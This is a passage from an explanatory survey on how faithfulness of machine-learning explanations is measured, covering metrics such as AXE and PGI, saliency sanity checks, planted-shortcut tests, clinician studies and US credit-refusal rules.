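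The tests show that F-Fidelity can detect random damage to an explanation. A misleading refusal letter is a different problem, because it gives a plausible but false reason. F-Fidelity also has a milder form of ROAR's problem, since the fine-tuned copy may respond differently from the model that made the decision. An auditor who can only query the lender's model could not make such a copy.

### Three choices inside every metric

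A better way of removing features would not settle the disagreement about delinquency and credit use, because the scores in that example were already exact. Shanklin and colleagues explain such disagreements by splitting a metric into three parts. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs that the evaluator tries. The *assessment rule* determines which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The *aggregation rule* combines the assessments into one number:

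Faithfulness = A[ ℓ(ω; s) ]

Here ω is a comparison drawn from a chosen distribution, ℓ is the assessment rule and A is the aggregation rule. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Six of them are:

| Metric | Comparisons | What counts in favour | Aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The attributions predict the change in score | Mean |
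| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced by reference values | Sets with larger total attributions cause larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | The score falls | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | All other features removed | The score stays high | Single comparison |
| PGI | Noise in the top features | The score moves in either direction | Mean |
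| PGU | Noise in the other features | The score hardly moves | Mean |

They argue that these metrics disagree because they measure different quantities. An explanation is faithful if it describes the model accurately, but the explanation "high debt" is ambiguous. It could mean that the refusal depended on high debt, which comprehensiveness tests, or that high debt was enough to support the refusal, which sufficiency tests. Faithfulness is therefore *incompletely specified* until someone decides what the explanation is for.

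An explanation's purpose can settle some of the choices. Shanklin and colleagues examined how one US bank selects the reasons it gives in refusal letters. They conclude that this setting favours a reference close to the approval line, because the letter explains why the lender did not approve the applicant. They do not think it settles how to treat joint effects. A letter meant to help people find errors in their records should probably name high credit use, but ranking factors by the effect of removing each one alone can also miss factors that matter. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both receive a score of zero.

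### Are some metrics simply poor instruments?

Another view is that some metrics measure faithfulness poorly. Sarpong and Commey report research by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular metrics correlated only weakly with each other, and the method that scored highest on one metric often scored lowest on another. Some scores also depended strongly on settings that the metrics' inventors had not documented. Sarpong and Commey conclude that evaluators should use several metrics, treat none as authoritative and report where the metrics disagree.

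Shanklin and colleagues accept that measurement error exists, for example when two procedures approximate the same agreed set of comparisons. Their explanation clearly fits the credit-use example, where there was no error to correct. It does not justify ROAR, which falls outside their scheme because it changes the model as well as the input. Blurring an attribution map is not a reason to call it more faithful to the model, whatever the purpose of the evaluation.

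In other cases, whether a metric is accurate depends on the claim it is used to test. The fall to 0.5 percent accuracy badly overstates how much information the missing pixels held, but it correctly describes how that particular network responds to photographs full of grey dots. An evaluator therefore has to fix the claim before asking how accurately a metric tests it. Otherwise, a lender evaluating its own explanations could compute every metric and then announce whichever claim matches the best score.

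When random explanations compare well with attribution methods, either the methods or the metric could be poor. Hooker and colleagues found that common attribution methods did no better than random under ROAR and concluded that the methods were poor, while Rawal and colleagues blamed the metrics when they found that PGI and PGU ranked random explanations particularly well. To choose between these interpretations, an evaluator needs independent evidence, such as a test on a model whose true explanation is known by design.

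### Scoring explanations with nearest neighbours

Rawal and colleagues propose a metric, AXE, that needs no altered inputs. They reason that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do, so the features it ranks highest should be enough to recover the model's output. AXE works as follows:

1. For each case, take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
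2. Find the k real cases that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the case's output from the model's outputs for those neighbours.
4. Report the share of cases for which the prediction is right.

Suppose a model outputs yes whenever a feature X₁ is above 0, and does not use a second feature X₂. The real cases form four clusters, around (2,2), (−2,2), (−2,−2) and (2,−2). For a case at (2,2), the nearest neighbours on X₁ all have the same output, so an explanation that names X₁ scores about 1. Only half of the nearest neighbours on X₂ have that output, so an explanation that names X₂ scores about 0.5. PGI scores both features zero until the noise is large enough to push X₁ below 0, and by then many of the altered inputs resemble no real case. Rawal and colleagues consider this a flaw in PGI, though zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether a small change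 would matter.

AXE can be coarse for a single case. For one patient whom a neural network had classified as diabetic, the plain gradient scored 0.4, LIME 0.6, Integrated Gradients 0.8 and SHAP 1.0. The calculation used five neighbours, so each neighbouring patient accounts for 0.2 of the score.

### The test on disguised models

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that base their real decisions on race or gender but respond to a harmless decoy feature when LIME or SHAP queries them with artificial inputs. They built these models from data on German credit applicants, defendants, and crime in US communities, with one or two decoys, giving ten settings. They then wrote the explanations by hand. Some correctly named the protected feature as the most important, and others named a decoy. A metric passed if its average score for the correct explanations was higher than for those naming any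 decoy.

| Metric | Settings passed | Settings failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AXE | 10 | 0 |
| PGI | 7 | 3 |
| PGU | 3 | 7 |

AXE scored the correct explanations between 0.955 and 1.000 and the decoys between 0.680 and 0.765. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) describe this result as a "100% success rate" in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. In one German credit setting, PGI scored the decoy higher than the true feature, at 0.148 against 0.032. PGI and PGU query the model with artificial inputs much as LIME does, so a disguise that fools LIME can fool them too.

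This test was easy for AXE partly because each model used a single feature for its real decisions, so neighbours who share that feature will almost always have the same output. A model in which race has a small influence among twenty other factors would be much harder to test. The correct explanation was also always among the candidates, whereas an auditor who saw only the lender's explanation might get a score of 0.75 and not know that another feature would score 1.00. An auditor with access to the applications and decisions could try each feature in turn.

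### What AXE misses

A feature can predict a model's output without having any effect on it. In the earlier example of a model that uses only debt, the people with high debt were exactly those with many credit cards. Nearest neighbours on the number of cards would recover every decision, so AXE would give a perfect score to a letter that wrongly cited "too many credit cards". Correlation may also explain why, in the crime data, explanations that named features other than race or the decoys scored about 0.79, since some of those features are probably correlated with race.

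This weakness exposes a conflict between two of AXE's principles. Rawal and colleagues hold that explanations should differ when models use different features, and that a model's behaviour on off-data inputs should not affect an explanation's score. Suppose one model uses only debt and another uses only the number of cards, but their outputs agree for every real applicant. AXE then gives any explanation the same score for both models. Only an artificial applicant with high debt and few cards would reveal the difference, and the second principle excludes that evidence.

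AXE also does not use the signs of the attributions. Reversing every sign would not change an explanation's score, but the letter might then list the applicant's strengths as reasons for refusal.

A metric based on prediction can also reward explanations that contain no information about how the model works. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced EVAL-X, a forerunner of AXE, which trains a separate evaluator on random subsets of features and measures how well it predicts the answer from the features an explanation selects. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tried to exploit this with film reviews. The researchers chose words using only the model's predicted labels, and ten words per review were enough for the evaluator to reach 83.7 percent accuracy. A lender could exploit AXE similarly by naming, for each applicant, whichever feature happens to group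 them with people who got the same decision.

### What the toolkits measure

Evaluators usually run these metrics from a software package. OpenXAI, which Rawal and colleagues used for their wider comparison, covers tabular data such as credit applications and measures faithfulness, stability and fairness. Some of its faithfulness metrics compare an explanation with a known correct one, by counting the top features the two share or checking whether the ranks and signs match. The others are PGI and PGU.

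For a logistic regression, OpenXAI treats the model's coefficients as the correct answer, which can penalise a correct attribution. In the earlier example of Risk = 3a + b, the coefficients are 3 and 1 but the applicant's Shapley values are 3 and 10, so comparing ranks would mark the Shapley values as wrong. Rawal and colleagues object that the coefficients are also the same for every applicant, so the comparison favours a single explanation for everyone. The scores are also insensitive to the size of the coefficients, so an explanation gets the same marks whether the two weights are 0.99 and 0.98 or 0.99 and 0.01. A neural network has no such coefficients, so OpenXAI can measure faithfulness only with PGI and PGU.

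Quantus, a Python library that Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2022, covers more properties. It groups its metrics under six headings: faithfulness, robustness to small changes in the input, localisation (whether the highlighted region contains the object), complexity (how few features the explanation uses), randomisation (whether the explanation changes when someone scrambles the model) and axioms such as completeness. Only the faithfulness group measures what infidelity, comprehensiveness and the prediction gaps measure. An explanation that names one irrelevant feature, for example, could score well on complexity.

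Faithfulness scores from standard datasets may not apply to a lender's own model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied one faithfulness test to groups of similarly accurate models. On California housing data, SHAP and LIME each failed the test 6 percent of the time. On wine quality data, SHAP failed 26 percent of the time and LIME 20 percent.

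## Do attributions reveal a fault that was planted on purpose?

An evaluator who builds the model knows what a correct explanation should contain. Researchers have used this knowledge to test attributions on models with known formulas, neural networks with scrambled weights and networks trained to take a shortcut. They have also tested whether people who see the explanations notice the fault.

### Transparent models treated as black boxes

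In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested LIME, SHAP and three other explainers using the outputs of models with known formulas. Every model was a sum of terms, some with one feature and some with several, so the correct explanation for each case was the value of each term.

An attribution has one number per feature, so it has no entry for a joint term. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group features that share a term and compare only the group totals. In the lending model, Risk = 2D + L + 3DL, the joint term 3DL links debt (D) and late payments (L). For an applicant with both, the true total is 6. The Shapley values of 3.5 and 2.5 also total 6, so this comparison counts them as correct, but it would also accept 106 and −100. To flag such cases, Carmichael and Scheirer report how closely the explainer's features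 match the model's terms. I calculate from their formula that the lending model would score 0.75, where 1 means that no grouping was necessary.

They fitted two kinds of additive model to real data, one made of smooth curves and one of small neural networks. The error below is 0 if the attributions are proportional to the true terms and 1 if the two are unrelated.

| Data | Additive model | LIME's error | SHAP's error |
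| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House prices | Curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| House prices | Neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Defendants | Curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| Defendants | Neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home-equity credit | Curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home-equity credit | Neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP recovered the true terms almost perfectly, but the design of the test nearly guarantees this. Exact interventional Shapley values differ from an additive model's terms only by the reference's share, which Carmichael and Scheirer add back. The same is true of the group totals here. The result is therefore good evidence that the software estimates Shapley values accurately on these models, but it is not evidence about how SHAP divides credit within a group.

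LIME's errors also come partly from the scoring, which can penalise LIME even when it perfectly describes the model's behaviour near the applicant. LIME returns slopes, and the researchers multiply each slope by the feature's value to get a contribution. Suppose one term is x² and the applicant has x = 3. The true contribution is 9, but the slope at that point is 6, so the calculated contribution is 6 × 3 = 18.

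In a test on 2,000 randomly generated formulas with up to 1,024 features, every explainer got worse as the number of features and interactions increased. SHAP stayed closest to the truth and produced an explanation for 91 percent of the formulas, compared with 39 percent for LIME. A conditioning version of SHAP did worse than the ordinary one. The two should have agreed because the features were independent, so the extra error probably came from estimation.

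Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that does badly on these models should not be expected to do well on a black box, which usually has more interactions. But a good score on these models doesn't show that an explainer will do well on a black box, because SHAP's near-perfect scores come from models where most features had a term to themselves, the easiest case for attribution.

### Scrambling the model

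If someone destroys what a network has learned, an explanation of that network ought to change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test that needs no answer key. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, with a number for each pixel, usually drawn as a heat map. The test works as follows:

1. Compute the map for a trained network.
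2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input, measuring each time how similar the new map is to the original.

In another version, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot explain how images relate to those labels.

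Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM. The maps from the two failing methods hardly changed however many layers the researchers scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. A crisp outline of a bird can easily convince a viewer that the network has recognised the bird.

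With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar, but the signs became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. The earlier model Risk = 3a + b shows why. For an applicant with a = 1 and b = 10 and a reference of zero, the attributions are 3 and 10. If we replace both weights with random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, b still gets the larger attribution in absolute size about 94 percent of the time because 10 is larger than 1, but that attribution is negative half the time. Bright pixels in an image likewise tend to get large attributions because their values are large.

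*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the original test depends on the images used. When a picture contains one object, a trained network and a scrambled one may both produce maps of that object because there is little else to highlight. The revised test uses pictures of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good map should highlight whichever object determines the label. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

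Another criticism, made mainly in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), concerns the order of scrambling. As *Playing the network backward* (2026) summarises it, structure from the input and the scale of the network's activations survive the scrambling, so similarity scores can stay deceptively high. The 2026 paper still uses the test but drops one common similarity measure for this reason.

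Whether attributions appear to reveal a planted fault can depend on the measure used to compare them. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) scrambled an image model that has a built-in explanation map. The map hardly changed by cosine similarity (0.963), but its ranking of image patches became negatively correlated with the original, and the overlap between the top tenth of patches fell to 0.109, about what chance would give. When all the values are positive, cosine similarity can be high even if their order is reversed. For example, attributions of 5 and 4 have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with attributions of 4 and 5.

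Researchers now tend to treat the test as one diagnostic among several. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), scrambling a network's last three layers barely changed the maps from one of the paper's own methods (rank correlation of about 1.00), though the paper also cites the test's known shortcomings. *GeoXplain* (2026) ran the test on a weather-forecasting model, and every attribution method passed once the scrambling reached the input layers. The paper calls passing necessary for a trustworthy attribution but not enough to establish scientific validity.

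Sarpong and Commey agree that the test is necessary but not sufficient. A program that printed random numbers would pass, and so would the lender's attribution software with two columns swapped by mistake, since its output would still change when the model did. The test is also less informative for SHAP than for image methods like Guided Backprop, because completeness already forces SHAP's numbers to add up to the scrambled model's new output.

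### Shortcuts that users suspect and shortcuts they don't

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted one by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

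The researchers applied 15 attribution methods to this network and compared the resulting maps with a reference map that assigned all the importance to the background. Identical maps score 1 on the similarity scale they used, and unrelated maps score close to 0. LIME scored 0.59 and Kernel SHAP 0.58, and most of the others scored between 0.44 and 0.70. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best under ROAR, scored only 0.06 and 0.08.

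The order changed with a softer key, which weighted the background by each method's own map of the same background without an animal. VarGrad now scored highest, at 0.98, and no method scored below 0.78. The softer key partly measures whether a method is consistent with itself, so a high score is weaker evidence that the map is right. Still, on either key most methods assigned a good deal of credit to the background, and someone looking for a background shortcut would probably have found it.

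The methods did worse at revealing wrong labels. When the researchers flipped 10 percent of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a network trained with the correct label, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. The maps may still be correct, since a network can rely on the same part of a dog whether it was trained to label it a dog or a bird.

All of this assumes that someone already suspects the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when nobody does. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images the network had put in other classes and measured what share moved to the shortcut's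 class. They required more than 85 percent to move for a shortcut model and less than 10 percent for a normal one.

A user who knew about a tag or stripes could use attributions to confirm that the network relied on them, but only by examining images that contained the shortcut and computing attributions for the class linked to it. The blur was hard to detect even for a user who knew about it.

A user with no suspicion may look only at ordinary images. The researchers compared the shortcut model's maps of such images with a normal model's maps and concluded that the methods did not reveal the unknown shortcut. Most of the maps did change, though. On hand X-rays with the tag as the shortcut, the similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backprop but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. But a real user has only one model and nothing to compare its maps with. Even a user with two models might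 see differences caused only by a different random seed.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for models that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
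| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad attributions | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as "stripes". Attributions made people a little more cautious, but their median rating was a noncommittal 3, and the warning didn't lower it. In the 2020 study, 54 people had done a similar task. They gave the shortcut model a median rating of 2 with gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. They rated models trained with wrong labels lower, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

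*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing explainers of any type on this task.

### When the answer key rewards the wrong thing

Guided Backprop, which had failed the scrambling test, matched the answer key for the hospital tag better than any other method. The reason becomes clearer from the maps of normal models, which had never learned to use the tag. The table shows how closely each method's maps matched the key when the tag was in the image:

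| Method | Hand X-rays, model uses tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dog photos, model uses tag | Dog photos, model ignores tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided Backprop also matched the key best when the model ignored the tag. A tag has sharp edges, so a method that behaves like an edge detector will highlight it whether or not the model uses it. The other methods have the same weakness to some degree. On dog photos, the gradient maps matched the key slightly better for the model that did not use the tag.

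A method can therefore earn most of its score against a fixed key for reasons unrelated to the model. The gap between the two columns is a fairer measure, because only a method that responds to the model can produce a gap. For Integrated Gradients, the gap is 0.21 on hand X-rays and 0.02 on dog photos, so an engineer who saw a highlighted tag on a dog photo would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used the tag.

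The answer key may also be wrong. In the experiment with birds and dogs, it assigned no credit to the animal. The test on empty backgrounds showed only that the background was enough for a correct answer, so the animal may have had some influence too. If the network took 70 percent of its evidence from the sky and 30 percent from the bird, an accurate map would score lower than one that ignored the bird. Carmichael and Scheirer object more broadly that planting a pattern in the data does not guarantee that the model reasons as the evaluator intended, even if it performs well.

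Tests on transparent models largely avoid both problems. The evaluator reads the correct answer from the model's formula, and 2,000 different formulas each have their own answer, so an explainer that ignored the model could not match those answers.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Even an accurate map of a fault helps only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They showed 457 clinicians in 13 US states case information, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, for patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

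Each set had nine cases. Two came without AI, three came with predictions from an ordinary model, and three came with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The biases were crude. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and whose heat map highlighted low bone density. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented it as a predictor of pneumonia, according to the university's caption to one of the heat maps. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another model attributed heart failure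 to overweight patients and highlighted their body fat.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. Their accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment does not rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no AI.

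These heat maps highlighted bones and fat when the question was about lungs and hearts. A faithful explanation of these models should do that, so the maps were not misleading, and a better attribution method would not have solved the problem.

More recent studies have mostly tested whether explanations help people more than AI predictions alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the AI's predictions and to 88.5 percent when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, but the second increase was not significant. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The model's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations made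 no significant further difference on average, though it helped some participants and made others less accurate.

Some results are more favourable. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that marked features of the individual image than with explanations based on typical examples. The comparison shows that the format of an explanation matters, but not how either group would have done without one.

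Teaching people about AI may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on it. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites Jabbour and colleagues alongside a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues, in which AI-literacy training did not eliminate clinicians' tendency to defer to a language model's advice. *Co-Defining Transparency* also reports that interfaces that make people think before accepting advice can reduce over-reliance but are less pleasant to use.

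### Data scientists and a model they could read

Clinicians may fail because they are not experts in machine learning, or because heat maps are vague. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested people who build models for a living, and gave some of them a model with built-in explanations.

The researchers started with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Six used an additive model whose curves they could read directly, and five used SHAP on boosted trees of nearly equal accuracy. Both models predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had corrupted the data, for example by changing the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. This made predicted income jump at that age. Only four people noticed a problem with the data. Three saw that two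 columns recorded the same information about education, and one saw that three names for federal employees meant the same thing.

On average, participants found 2.5 of six issues, while rating their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One user of the additive model saw the jump at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

That chart, the additive model's built-in explanation, accurately showed that the model added points for being 38. The participant took the explanation's accuracy as a reason to believe the model, which confuses explanation with justification. The same confusion can mislead someone reading a refusal letter.

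Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, again randomly assigning each to the additive model or SHAP. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important.

Users of the additive model read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than users of the other tool, and their confidence in the model fell further when the charts were wrong. But the false charts did not make users of either tool significantly more likely to voice suspicion or to rate the model as less ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants gave the model a favourable rating for deployment, and only 5.6 percent could accurately describe what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant.

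A built-in explanation removes doubt about whether the numbers describe the model, and it seems easier to read, but people can still trust it too much. Experience helped somewhat, since participants with more years in machine learning read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

An applicant would receive something close to a rearranged chart if the lender's attributions were wrong but the decision was unchanged. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar design that a lender could use. The researchers showed doctors a model's recommended insulin dose with an explanation in which they had shuffled the features and their contributions, and did not tell the doctors that the explanation was faulty.

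### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults are usually strong, visible and confined to one place, but natural faults don't have to be. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that turned out to rely on the type of scanner. A scanner's effect on an image may be spread across every pixel, which would make it more like the blurred background that attributions did not reveal than the tag that they did reveal.

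Faults are easier to spot in tabular data than in images in one respect, because each feature has a name. If a credit model relied on a column called "batch number", a list of attributions could show this without anyone having to interpret a heat map. But many faults involve features whose names don't look suspicious, such as a neighbourhood column that acts as a proxy for religion. Duplicate columns can also hide a fault, because they split its contribution and can let a harmless feature move to the top of the list.

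Attributions have found faults that nobody planted. For example, LIME showed that a classifier of posts about religion relied on words like "Posting". But nobody can count the unplanted faults that attributions missed, because those faults remain unknown. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that existing tests might not carry over to real use, and proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models.

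Failures on planted faults probably generalize better than successes. A method that misses a shortcut that affects 85 percent of images is unlikely to find one that affects 2 percent. A success shows only that the method worked on models like the one tested, and the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods rules out a guarantee that they work on every model. A lender could get more relevant evidence by training copies of its own model with progressively weaker planted faults and recording the strength at which the fault no longer appears in the letters.

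## What has happened where the law requires accurate reasons?

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for the reasons. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses a requested increase in credit. Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details.

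A lender must give specific reasons. According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a lender cannot just tell applicants that their score was too low, or pick the closest phrase from the regulation's sample list if it does not describe what the lender used. The official commentary, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored, and must include every one that was a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

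Regulation B does not prescribe a method for finding the principal reasons, but its commentary gives two examples. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods suit a scorecard, where each factor has its own points. With a black box, the lender first has to work out what each factor contributed, so the accuracy of the letter depends on the accuracy of the attribution. The regulation sets no measure or threshold for accuracy.

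The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, confirmed in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders who use complex algorithms owe applicants the same accurate reasons. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, note that in the 2022 circular the bureau also told lenders to "validate the accuracy" of explanation methods that approximate a model, but did not specify how. The bureau withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with other guidance. In April 2026 it published a final rule that removed the *effects test* from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend the harm. The rule kept the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. It also kept the notice requirements, so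 lenders that use black-box models still owe applicants accurate reasons.

### From a score to a letter

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, based its framework on discussions with large banks in a working group under a federal bank regulator's programme. The framework is not binding, and the banks did not necessarily endorse every practice in it.

The lender first chooses an explanation method. Some early adopters of machine learning trained a second, simpler model to predict the black box's outputs, and took the reasons from the simpler model. FinRegLab judges that lenders should not use such *proxy models* for notices, because they cannot accurately measure how much each feature matters in the original. Rudin objects to explanation models on similar grounds. LIME also fits a proxy, but a new one for each applicant. Nair and colleagues point out that a linear model fitted around a refused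 applicant may be a poor guide to how that applicant differs from an approved one with a very different profile.

Lenders with complex models increasingly use Shapley values. They often use a version of SHAP that fills in missing features by intervention for boosted trees, and they tend to use Integrated Gradients for neural networks. Some have begun to use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped features.

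The lender next chooses a reference to compare the applicant with. Much SHAP software uses a random sample of the development data by default, so the attributions show how the applicant differs from a typical person in that sample. Many lenders use approved applicants instead, since the letter has to explain a refusal. Others use everyone who applied. Some use the highest score the model can give, so that the reference stays the same when they move their cut-off.

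The lender then maps features to reasons. In FinRegLab's example, the four features that contributed most to a refusal all measured late payments on credit and store cards, so a letter with room for four reasons would have repeated the same one four times. When the lender adds up the contributions of the features mapped to each reason, late payments still come first with 0.7, but the letter can also list high credit utilisation (0.2), high unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1).

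Lenders disagree about how broad the groups of features should be. The phrase "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" helps someone who has never missed a mortgage payment to spot an error. But it could also lead someone to pay the mortgage before other debts, even though serious delinquency on those would hurt their score about as much. Some lenders therefore prefer the broader "recent delinquencies on credit accounts". FinRegLab warns that correlation alone does not justify grouping two features.

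The wording of a reason can also mislead about direction. Models often assign the lowest risk to people who use a moderate share of their credit, so "credit usage too high" would be false for an applicant whose usage was too low. Regulation B does not require a direction, but leaving it out can be just as misleading. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, one refused applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the age of the applicant's credit file was the second-largest contribution to the refusal. The researchers had deliberately built in a rule that newer files lower the risk of people who use a lot of their credit. A letter listing "length of credit history" would have been accurate, but almost any reader would have assumed that the history was too short.

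### Checking the reasons

FinRegLab describes a substitution test that lenders can run before and after they start using a model:

1. Take a refused applicant and compute the reasons for the letter.
2. For one reason, replace the applicant's values for all the features behind it with those of someone picked at random from the best applicants.
3. Rerun the model, and check that the score improves and that the reason moves down the list.
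4. Repeat this with other reasons, other good applicants and a large sample of refusals.
5. Try the same substitution with reasons that did not make the letter, and check that they improve the score less.

Part of this test is very easy to pass. When the new values match those of the reference, the group's Baseline Shapley value is zero by definition, so the reason disappears from the list whatever the model does. Replacing an applicant's value for almost any feature the model uses with that of one of the best applicants will also tend to improve the score.

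The fifth step is more demanding and would have flagged the letter in the example from Shanklin and colleagues, which lists delinquency and inquiries but omits high credit use. Replacing the applicant's credit use with a good applicant's would improve the score more than doing the same for either listed reason.

All the new values in a group come from one real person, so they are consistent with each other. They may still clash with the refused applicant's other features and create an off-data input. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test does not provide perfect ground truth, partly because features in different groups can be related.

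Once the model is in use, some lenders check whether similar applicants receive the same reasons for refusal. They also watch for changes in how often each reason appears, which could mean that the applicants, the credit policy or the model has changed. Customer complaints can reveal further problems.

### Tests of commercial tools

FinRegLab had earlier worked with researchers at Stanford to test the tools lenders can buy. Blattner and colleagues compared products from seven companies with open-source methods, including LIME and SHAP. The companies explained the same four models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, a boosted-tree model and a large neural network with hundreds of features. Four companies also supplied their own models. The data came from a representative sample of US credit records from 2009 to 2017.

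For refusal notices, the researchers tested three properties:

| Property | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity | Does the model also tend to refuse people who are similar on the named features? Does improving those features lower the predicted risk more than improving random or closely correlated ones? | Some tools passed; others did no better than random or correlated features |
| Consistency | Do different tools name the same features for the same applicant? | Tools with high fidelity mostly agreed, especially when the researchers allowed for related features |
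| Usability | Do the named features give the applicant a feasible path to approval within a year? | Changing a few features alone was unlikely to be enough; changing broader groups could be |

The fidelity test is fairly strict because the features a tool identifies must do better than features correlated with them. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models, so choosing a good tool matters most for lenders who use those models and depend on a tool to explain them. FinRegLab later reported that many tools based on SHAP had performed well, but others had not.

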